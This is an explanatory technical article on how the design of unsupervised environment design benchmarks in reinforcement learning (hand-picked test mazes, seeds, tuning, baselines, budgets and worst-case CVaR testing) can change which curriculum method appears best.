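# Evaluation pitfalls in unsupervised environment design benchmarks

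## What a UED benchmark compares

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, where an agent, usually a neural network, acts in a simulator and collects rewards. A learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the return, the total reward per episode. Many simulators can produce endless versions of the same task, such as mazes with different walls or hillsides with different slopes. In UED, an algorithm chooses which versions the agent practises on and revises the choice as the agent improves. Papers in the field usually claim that agents trained this way cope better with unfamiliar versions than agents trained on randomly drawn ones. Testing this claim requires a benchmark, and the benchmark's design can determine which method scores higher.

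### Levels

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "level" for any particular configuration of an environment, such as one arrangement of blocks or one race track. Levels share the same available actions and reward rule but differ in a set of free parameters, written θ.

Training runs in a loop. The program fills a batch with levels, lets the current agent act on each for a fixed number of steps, and passes the record to the learning algorithm, which in this literature is nearly always PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO changes the network slightly, and the loop starts again with a new batch. In the maze runs of Jiang and colleagues, 32 copies of the simulator run in parallel for 256 steps each, so one PPO update follows every 8,192 environment steps. A single network must act on every level using only what it observes.

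A curriculum is any rule that decides which levels enter the batch and when. The simplest alternative to an adaptive rule is domain randomisation (DR), which draws θ at random from a fixed distribution regardless of the agent's current ability.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), who introduced the term UED in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use the example of a robot picking objects out of a warehouse bin to explain why an algorithm might choose the training levels. The designer can write down what varies (the positions of the objects) but not which arrangements the robot should practise on. Uniform sampling tends to produce an agent that does well on average but fails on particular hard arrangements, because random draws seldom contain much structure. An adversary that builds whatever level gives the agent the lowest reward soon produces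 unsolvable levels, from which the agent learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues concede that UED may be unnecessary where a designer can list the important cases, as in many games.

### The maze

Most UED papers test on the same small task, a maze derived from the grid-world package MiniGrid. The grid measures 15×15 cells with a wall around the edge, which leaves 13×13 = 169 cells where the generator can place walls, a goal and a starting position. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. It never sees the whole maze. In Jiang and colleagues' version, it observes the 7×7 cells in front of it and the direction it is facing. Its network includes a recurrent layer because it needs some memory of where it has been.

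An episode lasts at most 250 steps. An agent that reaches the goal after T steps gets a reward of 1 − T/250, so arriving after 50 steps gives 0.8. An agent that never reaches the goal gets 0. Benchmarks mostly report the solve rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal, regardless of how many steps it takes.

The generator has a wall budget, commonly 25 or 60. A wall placed on an occupied cell has no effect, so a maze can have fewer walls than the budget allows. Twenty-five walls cover at most 15% of the free cells, and sixty at most 36%. Randomly placed walls can seal off the goal, so a random sample can include mazes with no solution.

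### Regret

An unsolvable maze and a merely difficult one look alike if all one records is that the agent failed. Regret separates them. It is the gap between the best return that any policy could achieve on a level and the return that the agent's own policy achieves there (a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions). On an unsolvable maze the best achievable return is 0, so the regret is 0 too. Write U^θ(π) for the expected return of policy π on level θ. The aim behind most UED methods, minimax regret, is then

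$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta}\; \Big[\max_{\pi'} U^{\theta}(\pi') - U^{\theta}(\pi)\Big].$$

The bracket is the regret. The formula selects the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible.

Minimizing maximum regret is a different aim from maximizing average return, as an example in the appendix of Dennis and colleagues shows. The example has five levels, and a return of 75 or more counts as success. Policy A earns 75 on every level. Each of five rival policies earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, and each rival fails on a different level. A ranks last by mean return, with 75 against 80 for each rival, although it is the only policy that succeeds on every level. The best possible return on each level is 100, so A's regret is 25 throughout, while each rival's regret is 100 on the level it fails. A therefore has the lowest maximum regret. An experimenter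 who trains for minimax regret but reports mean returns on random levels could rank the agents in the wrong order even if the code has no errors.

Dennis and colleagues prove that their method yields a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Jiang and colleagues prove similar results for replay methods but state that nothing guarantees training will reach an equilibrium. Because of this gap, the practical case for UED rests on experiments.

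There is a further gap between theory and practice. Nobody knows the best achievable return on an arbitrary level, so practical methods rank levels by a score function that stands in for regret. Two are common:

- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, R_max, subtracts the return that the network predicts at each step, V(o_t), and averages over the T steps of the episode: (1/T) Σ (R_max − V(o_t)).
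- Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which outcomes beat the network's predictions, and counts the steps on which they fell short as zero.

Both scores depend on the network's predictions, so a network that predicts badly ranks levels badly. MaxMC also does not distinguish a hard level from an impossible one if the agent has never solved either, because R_max is 0 in both cases.

### One iteration of each method

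Domain randomization (DR) has the shortest training loop. It samples new levels from a fixed distribution, which in the maze means placing the walls, goal and agent at random. It doesn't score the levels, and it uses every step the agent takes in the next update.

Prioritised level replay (PLR), from *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), adds a memory. New levels still come from a random generator, but a buffer keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to 4,000 of them in the 2021 maze experiments. Each iteration begins with a weighted coin toss. On one outcome PLR draws new random levels, on the other it draws old ones from the buffer, and in both cases the agent plays the levels, PPO updates it, and the levels receive fresh scores. (The published pseudocode treats one level at a time. Implementations usually handle a whole batch in parallel, as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points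 out.) The probability of replaying level i mixes two considerations:

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} \;+\; \rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}$$

The left-hand term favours levels with high scores, with rank 1 given to the highest. The right-hand term favours stale levels, whose scores may be out of date. Here c is the current episode count and C_i is the count when the level was last sampled. The settings matter a good deal. At β = 0.3, which Jiang and colleagues used in mazes, the top-ranked level gets about ten times (2^(1/0.3)) the score-based weight of the second-ranked level, and about 87% of that term's total. It keeps that share only until a new visit changes its score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the same mixture of rank and staleness.

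Robust PLR changes one step of plain PLR. The agent still plays the new random levels and the method still scores them, but PPO updates the agent only on replayed levels. Jiang and colleagues call this change counterintuitive, but argue that updates on random levels pull the agent away from the minimax-regret policy. They show that plain PLR's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best possible, where B⁻ and B⁺ are the lowest and highest possible returns and p is the probability of replay. Maze returns run from 0 to 1 and the experiments used p = 0.5, so the bound is 1, which is the whole range of returns and therefore guarantees nothing. Without the updates on random levels, the gap closes, at least at equilibrium.

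*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which keeps the loop of robust PLR and adds a second source of new levels. After the agent has trained on a batch of replayed levels, ACCEL makes small random edits to them, lets the agent play the edited copies without an update, and stores the copies that score high enough. For example, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) changes two of a terrain level's eight parameters by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levels can grow harder over many rounds of editing, so ACCEL does not have to find a hard and solvable level in a single random draw. In the published algorithm, the agent trains only on replayed levels.

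PAIRED, from Dennis and colleagues, has no buffer. It uses reinforcement learning to train three networks, a generator that builds the levels and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, that play them. In the maze, the generator places the agent, then the goal, and then up to 50 walls, one at a time. Both agents play each finished level several times. The generator's reward is an estimate of regret, calculated as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return. If both agents fail on an impossible maze, this reward is zero. Because faster solutions give higher returns, the reward is highest for the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. As the protagonist catches up, the generator has to build harder levels. All three networks update on every iteration, but the benchmark tests only the protagonist after training.

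Sampling for learnability (SFL), from *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), scores a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), instead of by regret, where p is now the agent's success rate on the level. A level scores 0.25 if the agent solves it half the time, 0.09 if it solves it nine times in ten, and 0 if it always or never solves it. The reasoning is that p measures how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much it can still improve. With the default settings, SFL draws 5,000 random levels, lets the agent play them without updating it, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability in a buffer. For the next 50 updates, it trains the agent on every step from batches of 256 levels, half from this buffer and half newly drawn at random. Then it discards the buffer and builds a new one.

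Learnability and regret differ most on a level that is solvable but that the agent always fails. Such a level has the highest possible regret and zero learnability. Rutherford and colleagues accept this, since an agent that never reaches the goal gets no reward to learn from. SFL and a perfect regret method would therefore train on different levels, and a test set full of solvable levels that the agent always fails would pose a different challenge to each method.

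### Five choices behind a comparison

Dennis and colleagues reported that PAIRED agents solved 40% of trials in Labyrinth, a hand-designed test maze, and 18% in another called Maze, while DR agents solved none in either. Each percentage comes from five training runs, each tested ten times per maze, so 18% is nine solved trials out of fifty.

Behind any such result lie five decisions, and a different answer to any one of them might have changed it.

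Researchers choose the test levels, which can be hand-drawn mazes, the output of another generator, or new samples from the training distribution. An agent trained in long corridors has an advantage in a labyrinth and perhaps none in an open room.

Experimenters also choose how many times to repeat the training. Each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes its randomness, and the same method can produce agents of quite different quality with different seeds. A difference between two methods therefore means little without knowing how much results vary between runs of the same method.

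Differences in tuning are harder to see. Every method has PPO's settings, such as the learning rate and discount factor. A replay method also has a replay rate, a buffer size, a score function, a temperature (the β above) and a staleness weight (ρ), none of which DR has. If an experimenter searches over all of a method's settings and keeps the best combination, the replay method gets many more chances at a good result than DR.

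The DR baseline also depends on which generator produces the random levels. DR on mazes of up to 25 walls and DR on mazes of up to 60 walls are different baselines with the same name. The generator affects the methods compared with DR too, because PLR, robust PLR and SFL all search for levels among a random generator's draws, and they will rarely find a good level that the generator almost never produces.

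Finally, the methods need equal budgets. Simulator steps, PPO updates and hours of computing are all reasonable units, but budgets that are equal in one unit can be unequal in another because methods such as robust PLR use some simulator steps only to score levels, without updating the policy.

### Four studies that recur

*minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) reimplements the maze task and the main UED methods in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs to run on graphics processors. It compares its versions of DR, PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL with an older PyTorch implementation. It also adds variants of robust PLR and ACCEL that play new and replayed levels (and, for ACCEL, edited levels) at the same time instead of in turn.

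Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) wrote *JaxUED*, a second JAX library, which puts each family of methods in roughly one file so that researchers can read and alter it. They gave the methods the same network and the same values for all shared settings, and found that DR was competitive with the curricula.

Rutherford and colleagues use four domains: the MiniGrid maze, the grid world XLand-Minigrid, and single-robot and multi-robot versions of the navigation simulator JaxNav. They compare SFL with DR, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL. They test each agent on the levels where it does worst out of a large random sample, rather than on hand-designed levels.

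Gilewicz and colleagues studied the same question in walking robots in October 2026. They trained five simulated quadrupeds with fourteen curricula, using five seeds per combination, for a total of 350 runs. Each level is a piece of terrain defined by eight numbers, such as slope, stair height and width, and gap size. An episode counts as a success if the robot never falls and ends far enough from where it started.

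| Study | Test levels | Seeds | Tuning | Random baseline | Budget held equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues, *minimax* | Maze test set from earlier papers | 10 | Separate search for each method, judged on three validation mazes | Random walls, goal and start | 30,000 PPO updates |
| Coward and colleagues, *JaxUED* | Held-out mazes from earlier papers | 10 | Shared settings, close to those of *minimax* | Up to 25 or up to 60 walls | 245.76 million environment steps |
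| Rutherford and colleagues, *No Regrets* | Worst cases among 10,000 random solvable levels | 10 or 5, by domain | SFL settings chosen per domain | Random levels of each domain | Computing time or PPO updates, by domain |
| Gilewicz and colleagues, quadrupeds | Random terrain at graded difficulty, plus seven structured families | 5 | One PPO set-up for all methods | Uniform terrain, with easy and mixed-difficulty controls | 300 million or 1 billion environment steps, by robot |

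The same method name can refer to different algorithms in different rows. The main ACCEL baseline in *No Regrets* updates the agent on new and edited levels as well as replayed ones, and the variant that learns only from replayed levels is listed separately as "robust" ACCEL. The quadruped benchmark uses the name SFL for robust PLR with learnability as its score, without the periodic rebuilding of the buffer. In *JaxUED*, DR and PLR differ both in how they choose levels and in what they do when an episode ends early. DR moves on to a new level, while PLR restarts the same one so that its score can be based on several attempts.

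## Hand-picked held-out test levels

The maze papers share test levels as well as a task. Most of these levels are fixed layouts that a researcher chose. No agent trains on them, and a method's main reported result is usually its average score across the whole set.

### How the maze set grew

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED agents on six kinds of maze. Two differed from the training mazes only in having a number of walls outside the training range, and the researchers expected every method to handle those. Four Rooms had a familiar number of walls, but in a simple arrangement that random placement seldom produces, and an agent can usually cross it in nearly straight lines. The other three, 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, were designed by a human "to be challenging navigation tasks" with much longer routes to the goal. Dennis and colleagues chose their settings using separate levels: a different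 maze, a different labyrinth, a nine-room layout, and mazes with 5 and 40 walls.

In their 2021 replay paper, Jiang and colleagues kept the three hard mazes, dropped the three easy ones and added five more, for a total of eight. They said this was to test transfer to unfamiliar kinds of maze more comprehensively. Two of the additions, PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor, are generators that produce a new layout for each attempt. The table gives the scores of four methods after 250 million training steps with a budget of 25 walls, averaged over ten runs. Most have a standard error of about 0.1.

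| Test maze | First used | What it demands | DR | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labyrinth | 2020 | Following a spiral | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Labyrinth2 | 2021 | Following the same spiral, rotated | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 2020 | Backing out of dead ends in a binary-tree maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Maze2 | 2021 | The same in another binary-tree maze | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
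| SixteenRooms | 2020 | Searching up to 16 rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 2021 | Searching a second such layout | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| PerfectMaze | 2021 | Solving a newly generated maze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| LargeCorridor | 2021 | Finding which corridor ends at the goal | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Mean | | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Later libraries reused the set. *minimax* reproduces the earlier mazes exactly, including what it calls the "full OOD benchmark" of 2021 (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training levels). Rutherford and colleagues report using the same hand-designed MiniGrid levels as JaxUED, and credit them to the PAIRED, *minimax* and JaxUED papers.

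The people who assembled this set also proposed the methods it was used to rank. Michael Dennis co-wrote the PAIRED, replay and *minimax* papers, and Minqi Jiang co-wrote the last two. This is normal in a small field and no sign of bad faith, but it means no outside party chose the levels.

Scores on the same layouts still aren't comparable between papers when the agents see different amounts of the maze. The agents in the papers by Dennis and colleagues and by Rutherford and colleagues see a 5×5 patch, while those in the 2021 replay paper see 7×7. Seeing 49 cells instead of 25 makes the search easier.

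### Are the levels arbitrary?

Rutherford and colleagues object to this way of testing. Their argument has two premises:

- **Arbitrariness:** the hand-designed levels are arbitrary, so the average over them does not estimate performance on any defined population of levels.
- **Worst cases:** a central claim of UED is that it produces agents that are robust to the worst solvable levels, and a handful of hand-designed mazes does not test that claim.

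The proposed remedy is to score each agent on the random levels where it performs worst, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Someone could accept either premise without the other.

There were reasons for including particular levels. Maze requires an agent to back out of dead ends, and in LargeCorridor the goal may lie at the end of any corridor. But these reasons don't determine which other levels belong in the set or how much each should count. The average weights every level equally, so spirals make up a quarter of the 2021 score because the set includes both Labyrinth and a rotated copy of it. Without the copy, they would make up a seventh.

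These weights affect the results. DR averages 0.10 and plain PLR 0.35 on the two spirals and the two binary-tree mazes, but both average 0.65 on the remaining four entries. Plain PLR's entire lead over DR therefore comes from half of the set. The published benefit of replay would have doubled if the test had included only the spirals and tree mazes, and disappeared if it had included only the rooms and corridors.

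The choice of test levels can also reverse the ranking of two methods. DR beats PAIRED by about 0.38 to 0.20 over the eight mazes, but PAIRED leads by 0.20 to 0.10 on Labyrinth and Maze2 alone. With standard errors of 0.1, this isn't evidence that PAIRED is better at those two mazes, but a paper that tested only on them could easily have reported that it beats DR.

The premise that the choice of test levels is arbitrary holds for the average score. It has less force against the individual rows of the table, because "robust PLR solves this labyrinth more often than DR does" is a definite claim. The problem arises when a paper adds up the rows and presents the total as a measure of general ability.

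### Uncertainty over levels and uncertainty over seeds

Averages over a small set of levels are also coarse. With L levels, raising the solve rate on one level from 0 to 1 raises the average by 1/L, which is 0.125 for eight levels and 0.083 for twelve. Related levels can make the jump larger. An agent that learns to follow a spiral will probably solve both Labyrinth and Labyrinth2, which would add 0.25 to an eight-level average.

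Leading methods often differ by much less than one test level could contribute to the average score. Jiang and colleagues report in *minimax* that robust PLR solves 0.82 of the test mazes and ACCEL 0.83, each with a standard deviation of 0.02 over ten runs. The gap of 0.01 is about an eighth of what one level could contribute to the average over a set of twelve. The standard deviations measure only how much the results vary between training runs tested on the same mazes, so they don't show how the methods would compare on other mazes.

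Suppose, generously, that the test levels were a random sample from some population. Two methods each have R training runs, and the experimenter tests every run on the same L levels. The variance of the measured difference D between the methods is then roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{level}}}{L} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{both}}}{LR}.$$

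Here σ_level measures how much the true difference between the methods varies from level to level, σ_seed covers runs that turn out better or worse overall, and σ_both covers runs that happen to be good or bad at a particular level. More seeds shrink the last two terms towards zero but don't affect the first, which doesn't contain R. Running a thousand seeds would therefore show precisely how two methods compare on these eight mazes, but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how they compare on a ninth.

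The 2021 scores give an estimate of the size of the level term. In table order, robust PLR's lead over DR is 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, −0.1, 0.0, 0.3 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.23. The eight levels are not independent, since six of them form three pairs of similar mazes. Treating them as independent draws gives a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.44 for the mean lead. Averaging each pair first leaves five families of maze and widens the interval to between −0.03 and 0.51, which includes zero. Some of the spread is seed noise, so more seeds would narrow the interval somewhat, but would not eliminate it.

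Jiang and colleagues found robust PLR's advantage over DR statistically significant (p < 0.05) when both had the same number of network updates. This is consistent with the interval above because they aggregated scores over all the test mazes and so treated the mazes as fixed, whereas the interval is about performance on untested mazes. A defender of the benchmark may reply that the eight mazes were never meant to be a sample. In that case the level term disappears, but the result applies only to those eight mazes.

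The same paper contains a much sturdier test, a car-racing task with 20 tracks that replicate official Formula One circuits, none of which were designed by UED researchers. Robust PLR's mean return is higher than DR's on every track, by between 91 points (the Netherlands) and 292 points (Bahrain), so no selection or reweighting of these tracks could put DR ahead. If we treat the tracks as a sample of circuits, the average lead is roughly 165 to 215 points.

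The comparison between robust PLR and AttentionAgent, an earlier racing agent, is less clear. Jiang and colleagues evaluated a single trained AttentionAgent model. Its mean is lower than robust PLR's (477 against 534), but each agent wins on ten tracks. The per-track results show that this comparison would depend heavily on which tracks were chosen.

### Do hand-designed mazes test the worst case?

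A fixed set of test mazes can show that an agent's worst-case performance is poor, although it can't show that it is good. Every maze in the set has a solution, so an agent that never solves the level named Maze has a worst-case solve rate of 0, however well it does elsewhere. DR scored 0.0 on both binary-tree mazes in 2021, which refutes any claim that this DR agent can handle all solvable mazes.

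Failure on these eight mazes can show that an agent isn't robust, but solving them all can't show that it is, because the agent could still fail on a ninth. All agents face the same mazes even though their weaknesses differ, and nobody searched for the level on which each agent is weakest.

Averaging discards most of the set's information about bad cases. The lowest score in each column of the table is 0.0 for DR, 0.0 for PAIRED, 0.3 for plain PLR and 0.4 for robust PLR. These minimums are rough, since the lowest of eight noisy numbers tends to be too low, but they are more relevant to minimax regret than the means are. For the racing tracks, Jiang and colleagues took the worst of ten attempts on each track, averaged it over runs, and found that robust PLR had higher minimums than the other methods on many tracks.

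### What random levels leave out

The best defence of hand-designed levels is that random generators leave out whole classes of level. One example is the perfect maze, in which exactly one route joins any two points. On the 13×13 interior of the MiniGrid task, the usual way of drawing one, with corridors one cell wide, uses a 7×7 lattice of 49 open cells joined by 48 single-cell openings. The other 72 of the 169 cells are walls, so a generator with a budget of 25 or 60 walls cannot produce such a maze.

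Other structures are possible but extremely rare. Dennis and colleagues remark that random placement is very unlikely to produce the maze-like passages PAIRED learned to build. If a spiral turns up once in a billion draws, a test on 10,000 random levels will almost certainly not include one. This problem applies to the alternative that Rutherford and colleagues propose, because their random MiniGrid levels contain at most 60 walls. An agent could do well on even the worst levels in such a sample and still fail to solve a perfect maze.

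This gap matters because real settings have structure. People build corridors, staircases and shelves, and don't scatter obstacles uniformly. The behaviour of trained agents also gives the defence some support. Robust PLR agents in the 2021 experiments learned something close to the right-hand rule, which means keeping one hand on the wall while walking. This is a general skill rather than a memory of one layout. The rule eventually leads through any perfect (loop-free) maze but can circle a free-standing block forever, so a test set with many perfect mazes rewards it more than a set of scattered blocks would.

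Rutherford and colleagues still report scores on hand-designed levels alongside their random ones. In the multi-robot version of their navigation task, the hand-designed set includes levels with one, two, four and ten robots, while training and the random test levels always use four. Only the hand-designed set therefore tests whether a policy copes with a different number of robots. SFL beat the existing UED methods on both sets in this version of the task.

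In MiniGrid, most methods scored about the same on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst random levels. SFL's advantage may lie in levels unlike the hand-designed ones, or the hand-designed set may be too small and coarse to show an advantage that exists there too. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Random and structured terrain for quadrupeds

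The walking-robot benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues allows a better comparison, because it tests the same trained agents on large sets of both random and structured terrains. The random set contains 2,048 terrains at difficulty 0.25, where every feature deviates from flat ground by a quarter of its full amount. The held-out suite contains seven structured families: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and random blocks. Each family has 64 levels at each of four strengths, for a total of 1,792.

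A random draw rarely resembles these structured terrains. Each draw sets the slope, bumps, trenches and blocks as well as the stairs, so it produces a plain staircase only when the other four features are all close to flat. If "close to flat" covers a tenth of each feature's range, about one full-difficulty draw in 10,000 will be a plain staircase.

Among the leading curricula, DR-easy trains on random terrain at difficulty 0.1 and never adapts. Terrain-CL, the standard curriculum for legged robots, makes a terrain harder when at least half the robots on it succeed and easier when they don't get far. ACCEL-LP ranks levels by how much the agent's return has changed since the last visit, and ACCEL-grow adds edits that push features further from flat. PAIRED+BiBC adds a step to PAIRED in which its two agents learn to imitate each other.

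| Robot | Leader on random levels | Its score on the held-out suite | Leader on the held-out suite | Its score on random levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow, 91.2% | 59.0% | ACCEL-grow, 59.0% | 91.2% |
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP, 64.0% | 40.4% | Terrain-CL, 45.8% | 62.3% |
| Go2 | Terrain-CL, 34.1% | 27.7% | ACCEL, 33.4% | 27.8% |
| Barkour | Terrain-CL, 60.1% | 42.8% | SFL, 45.2% | 31.1% |
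| Spot | PAIRED+BiBC, 17.9% | 23.2% | PAIRED+BiBC, 23.2% | 17.9% |

The leading method changes between random levels and the held-out suite on three of the five robots. Such a change can be trivial when several methods are nearly tied, so Gilewicz and colleagues also report a top group for each test, which contains the best method and all those not significantly worse. On Barkour, Terrain-CL loses first place to SFL on the held-out suite but stays in the top group, so the change may be due to chance. On Go1 and Go2, the leader on random levels drops out of the top group on the held-out suite.

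Some gaps between methods change considerably from random levels to the structured suite. On Barkour, SFL is 29 points behind Terrain-CL on random levels but 2.4 points ahead on the suite. On Go1, DR-easy and Terrain-CL solve nearly the same share of random levels (61.6% and 62.3%), but 38.6% and 45.8% of the suite. Seed noise does not explain this 7.2-point gap, since the standard deviation over five seeds is below one point for both methods on the suite. With random levels alone, the non-adaptive control would have appeared to do as well as the standard curriculum.

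The two sets differ in feature strength as well as structure. The random set has weak features throughout, while the suite presents one feature at a time at several strengths. DR-easy trains on very gentle terrain, so it may fail on the suite because of the stairs' height rather than their structure. The result therefore does not prove that structured terrain tests something that random terrain can't.

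When Gilewicz and colleagues tested Go1 on random levels at full difficulty, Terrain-CL came first with 19.1%. It also leads on the structured suite, so a harder random test would have produced the same winner for this robot. (On Go2, Barkour and Spot, no method solved more than 5.0% at full difficulty, which leaves little to compare.) The choice of test set certainly changes the ranking on these robots, but it is unclear how much of the change comes from structure and how much from difficulty. Testing on random and structured levels matched for difficulty would answer this.

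Random test levels also don't fully avoid arbitrariness, because a person still has to define the population they are drawn from. Difficulty 0.25 was sensibly chosen as the headline setting because most of the robots had almost no chance at full difficulty, but the choice affects which method leads. On Go1, ACCEL-LP leads at 0.25 and Terrain-CL leads at full difficulty.

The 1,792 levels give a precise estimate of performance on these seven families, but performance on structured terrain in general remains uncertain. Seven families are a small sample, and the two stair families are closely related, as are the two slope families. More instances per family don't reduce this uncertainty, and neither do more seeds, because neither adds new families.

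### Has reuse fitted the methods to the mazes?

Researchers have used the maze set since 2020, and a test set can become less reliable with repeated use. If they keep the ideas that score well on it and drop the rest, methods may gradually overfit to its mazes even though no one trains on them.

The test levels could have influenced development choices in at least two ways. Jiang and colleagues (2021) selected settings by the average return on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze, and then included those mazes in the final result. *minimax* used the same three mazes for tuning. Jiang and colleagues also chose their training generator after seeing test results. With a budget of 50 walls, DR and all the replay methods solved nearly all of the test mazes after about 500 million steps. The researchers judged that setting too simple to be informative and ran their main comparison with 25 walls. This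 decision was defensible, but it selects for conditions in which the methods look different.

The 2021 scores allow a crude check of the first route, because each of the three tuning mazes has a variant that was not used for tuning. Robust PLR averages 0.55 on Labyrinth and Maze and 0.50 on Labyrinth2 and Maze2. Plain PLR does slightly worse on the tuning mazes than on the variants (0.30 against 0.40), and DR gets 0.10 on both. These scores show no sign of overfitting. All four methods in the table do better on SixteenRooms than on SixteenRooms2, which could suggest overfitting, but SixteenRooms2 may simply be harder. With standard errors of 0.1, a modest effect would not be visible.

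This check covers tuning within one paper. These benchmark papers don't test whether six years of reuse across many papers has fitted the methods to the set. It would take little work to generate a few hundred new spirals, binary-tree mazes and room layouts of matching difficulty, and run the saved agents of old and new methods on them. If the newer methods lost more of their advantage on the new mazes than the older ones did, reuse would be the likely cause.

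## Testing on the worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues replace hand-designed mazes with the levels on which each agent does worst, which they find by searching a large random sample. This test is closer to what minimax regret is meant to guarantee.

### The protocol

For each trained agent, the experimenter takes four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that all have a solution.
2. Run the agent for 10 episodes on each level and record its solve rate there.
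3. Pick out the α% of levels with the lowest solve rates. At α = 1, that is 100 levels.
4. Run the agent again on those levels only, and average the new solve rates.

Rutherford and colleagues do this for each training run at a range of α values, and report the mean and standard error across runs. At α = 100, the score is the mean solve rate on random levels.

The score estimates the conditional value at risk (CVaR), for which *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the general definition. Write F(z) for the share of levels on which the agent's solve rate is at most z, and α as a fraction instead of a percentage. Then

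$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha} \text{VaR}_{\gamma}\, d\gamma, \qquad \text{VaR}_{\gamma} = \min\{z : F(z) \ge \gamma\}.$$

VaR_γ, the value at risk, is the solve rate that marks off the worst fraction γ of levels, and CVaR averages these marks from the very worst level up to the fraction α. With N levels sorted from worst to best, where p₍ᵢ₎ is the solve rate on the i-th, the integral becomes a plain average of the first αN:

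$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} p_{(i)}.$$

The protocol ranks levels rather than individual episodes, so an agent that solves every level 80% of the time scores 0.8 at every α. If it ranked episodes, the same agent would score 0 on its worst 20%, because those would all be failures.

The same 2021 paper gives an equivalent definition of CVaR as the lowest average solve rate that an opponent can force by changing how often each level appears, without making any level more than 1/α times as common as it was. CVaR therefore measures robustness to changes in the frequency of levels. At α = 1%, the opponent can make a level up to 100 times as common. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the solve rate on the worst level.

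If the best possible policy always solves a level, an agent with solve rate p on that level has a regret of 1 − p, counting successes and ignoring speed. The worst-case solve rate is then 1 minus the mean regret over the levels where regret is highest. This only works on solvable levels, because regret is zero on an impossible level.

### Results

In single-agent JaxNav, all the methods had similar mean solve rates over the full sample of levels, but SFL was ahead over a wide range of smaller α. Both results can hold at once because the agents solve most levels. The overall mean is α × CVaR_α + (1 − α) × (the mean on the remaining levels), so a gap on the worst levels shrinks by a factor of α on its way into the overall mean. Suppose two agents always solve the same 95% of levels, and on the other 5% one succeeds a fifth of the time and the other three-fifths. Their overall means are 0.96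 and 0.98, while their scores on the worst 5% are 0.2 and 0.6. (An interquartile mean taken across levels would discard exactly the levels that separate them.)

The arithmetic also shows that a lead at small α has limited value. Someone who sends a robot into randomly drawn rooms would barely notice the difference between these two agents, but the difference matters to someone who needs the robot to cope with every room, or who doubts that the generator produces hard rooms as often as they occur in the world.

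Rutherford and colleagues added an oracle to the JaxNav comparison, a version of SFL that scores levels by 1 − p and draws only solvable ones. The oracle matched SFL on the worst levels. Without the solvability filter, the same score performed poorly because it filled the training buffer with impossible levels. These results suggest that the older methods fall behind because they estimate regret poorly. The results are weaker evidence that learnability is a better target than regret.

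In Minigrid, the hand-designed mazes barely separated the methods, and SFL's lead on the worst random levels depends on how dense the mazes are. When Rutherford and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, all the methods performed very similarly, and the robust versions of PLR and ACCEL did slightly better than the rest at small α. When they halved the maximum obstacle density in JaxNav, SFL kept its lead. Their explanation is that moves in Minigrid are exact, so a maze is hard only if it has enough walls to be complicated, while a JaxNav robot also has to steer around each obstacle. A score on the worst 1% of levels cannot be interpreted without knowing which generator drew the levels.

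In XLand-Minigrid, each level is a set of rules and a goal from a database of three million, and the agent has to adapt to the rules as it plays. ACCEL cannot be used here because it works by editing levels, and levels from a fixed database cannot be edited. SFL beat PLR and DR on the worst levels and on mean return over the ordinary evaluation set, so the worst-case test confirmed a ranking that mean return already showed.

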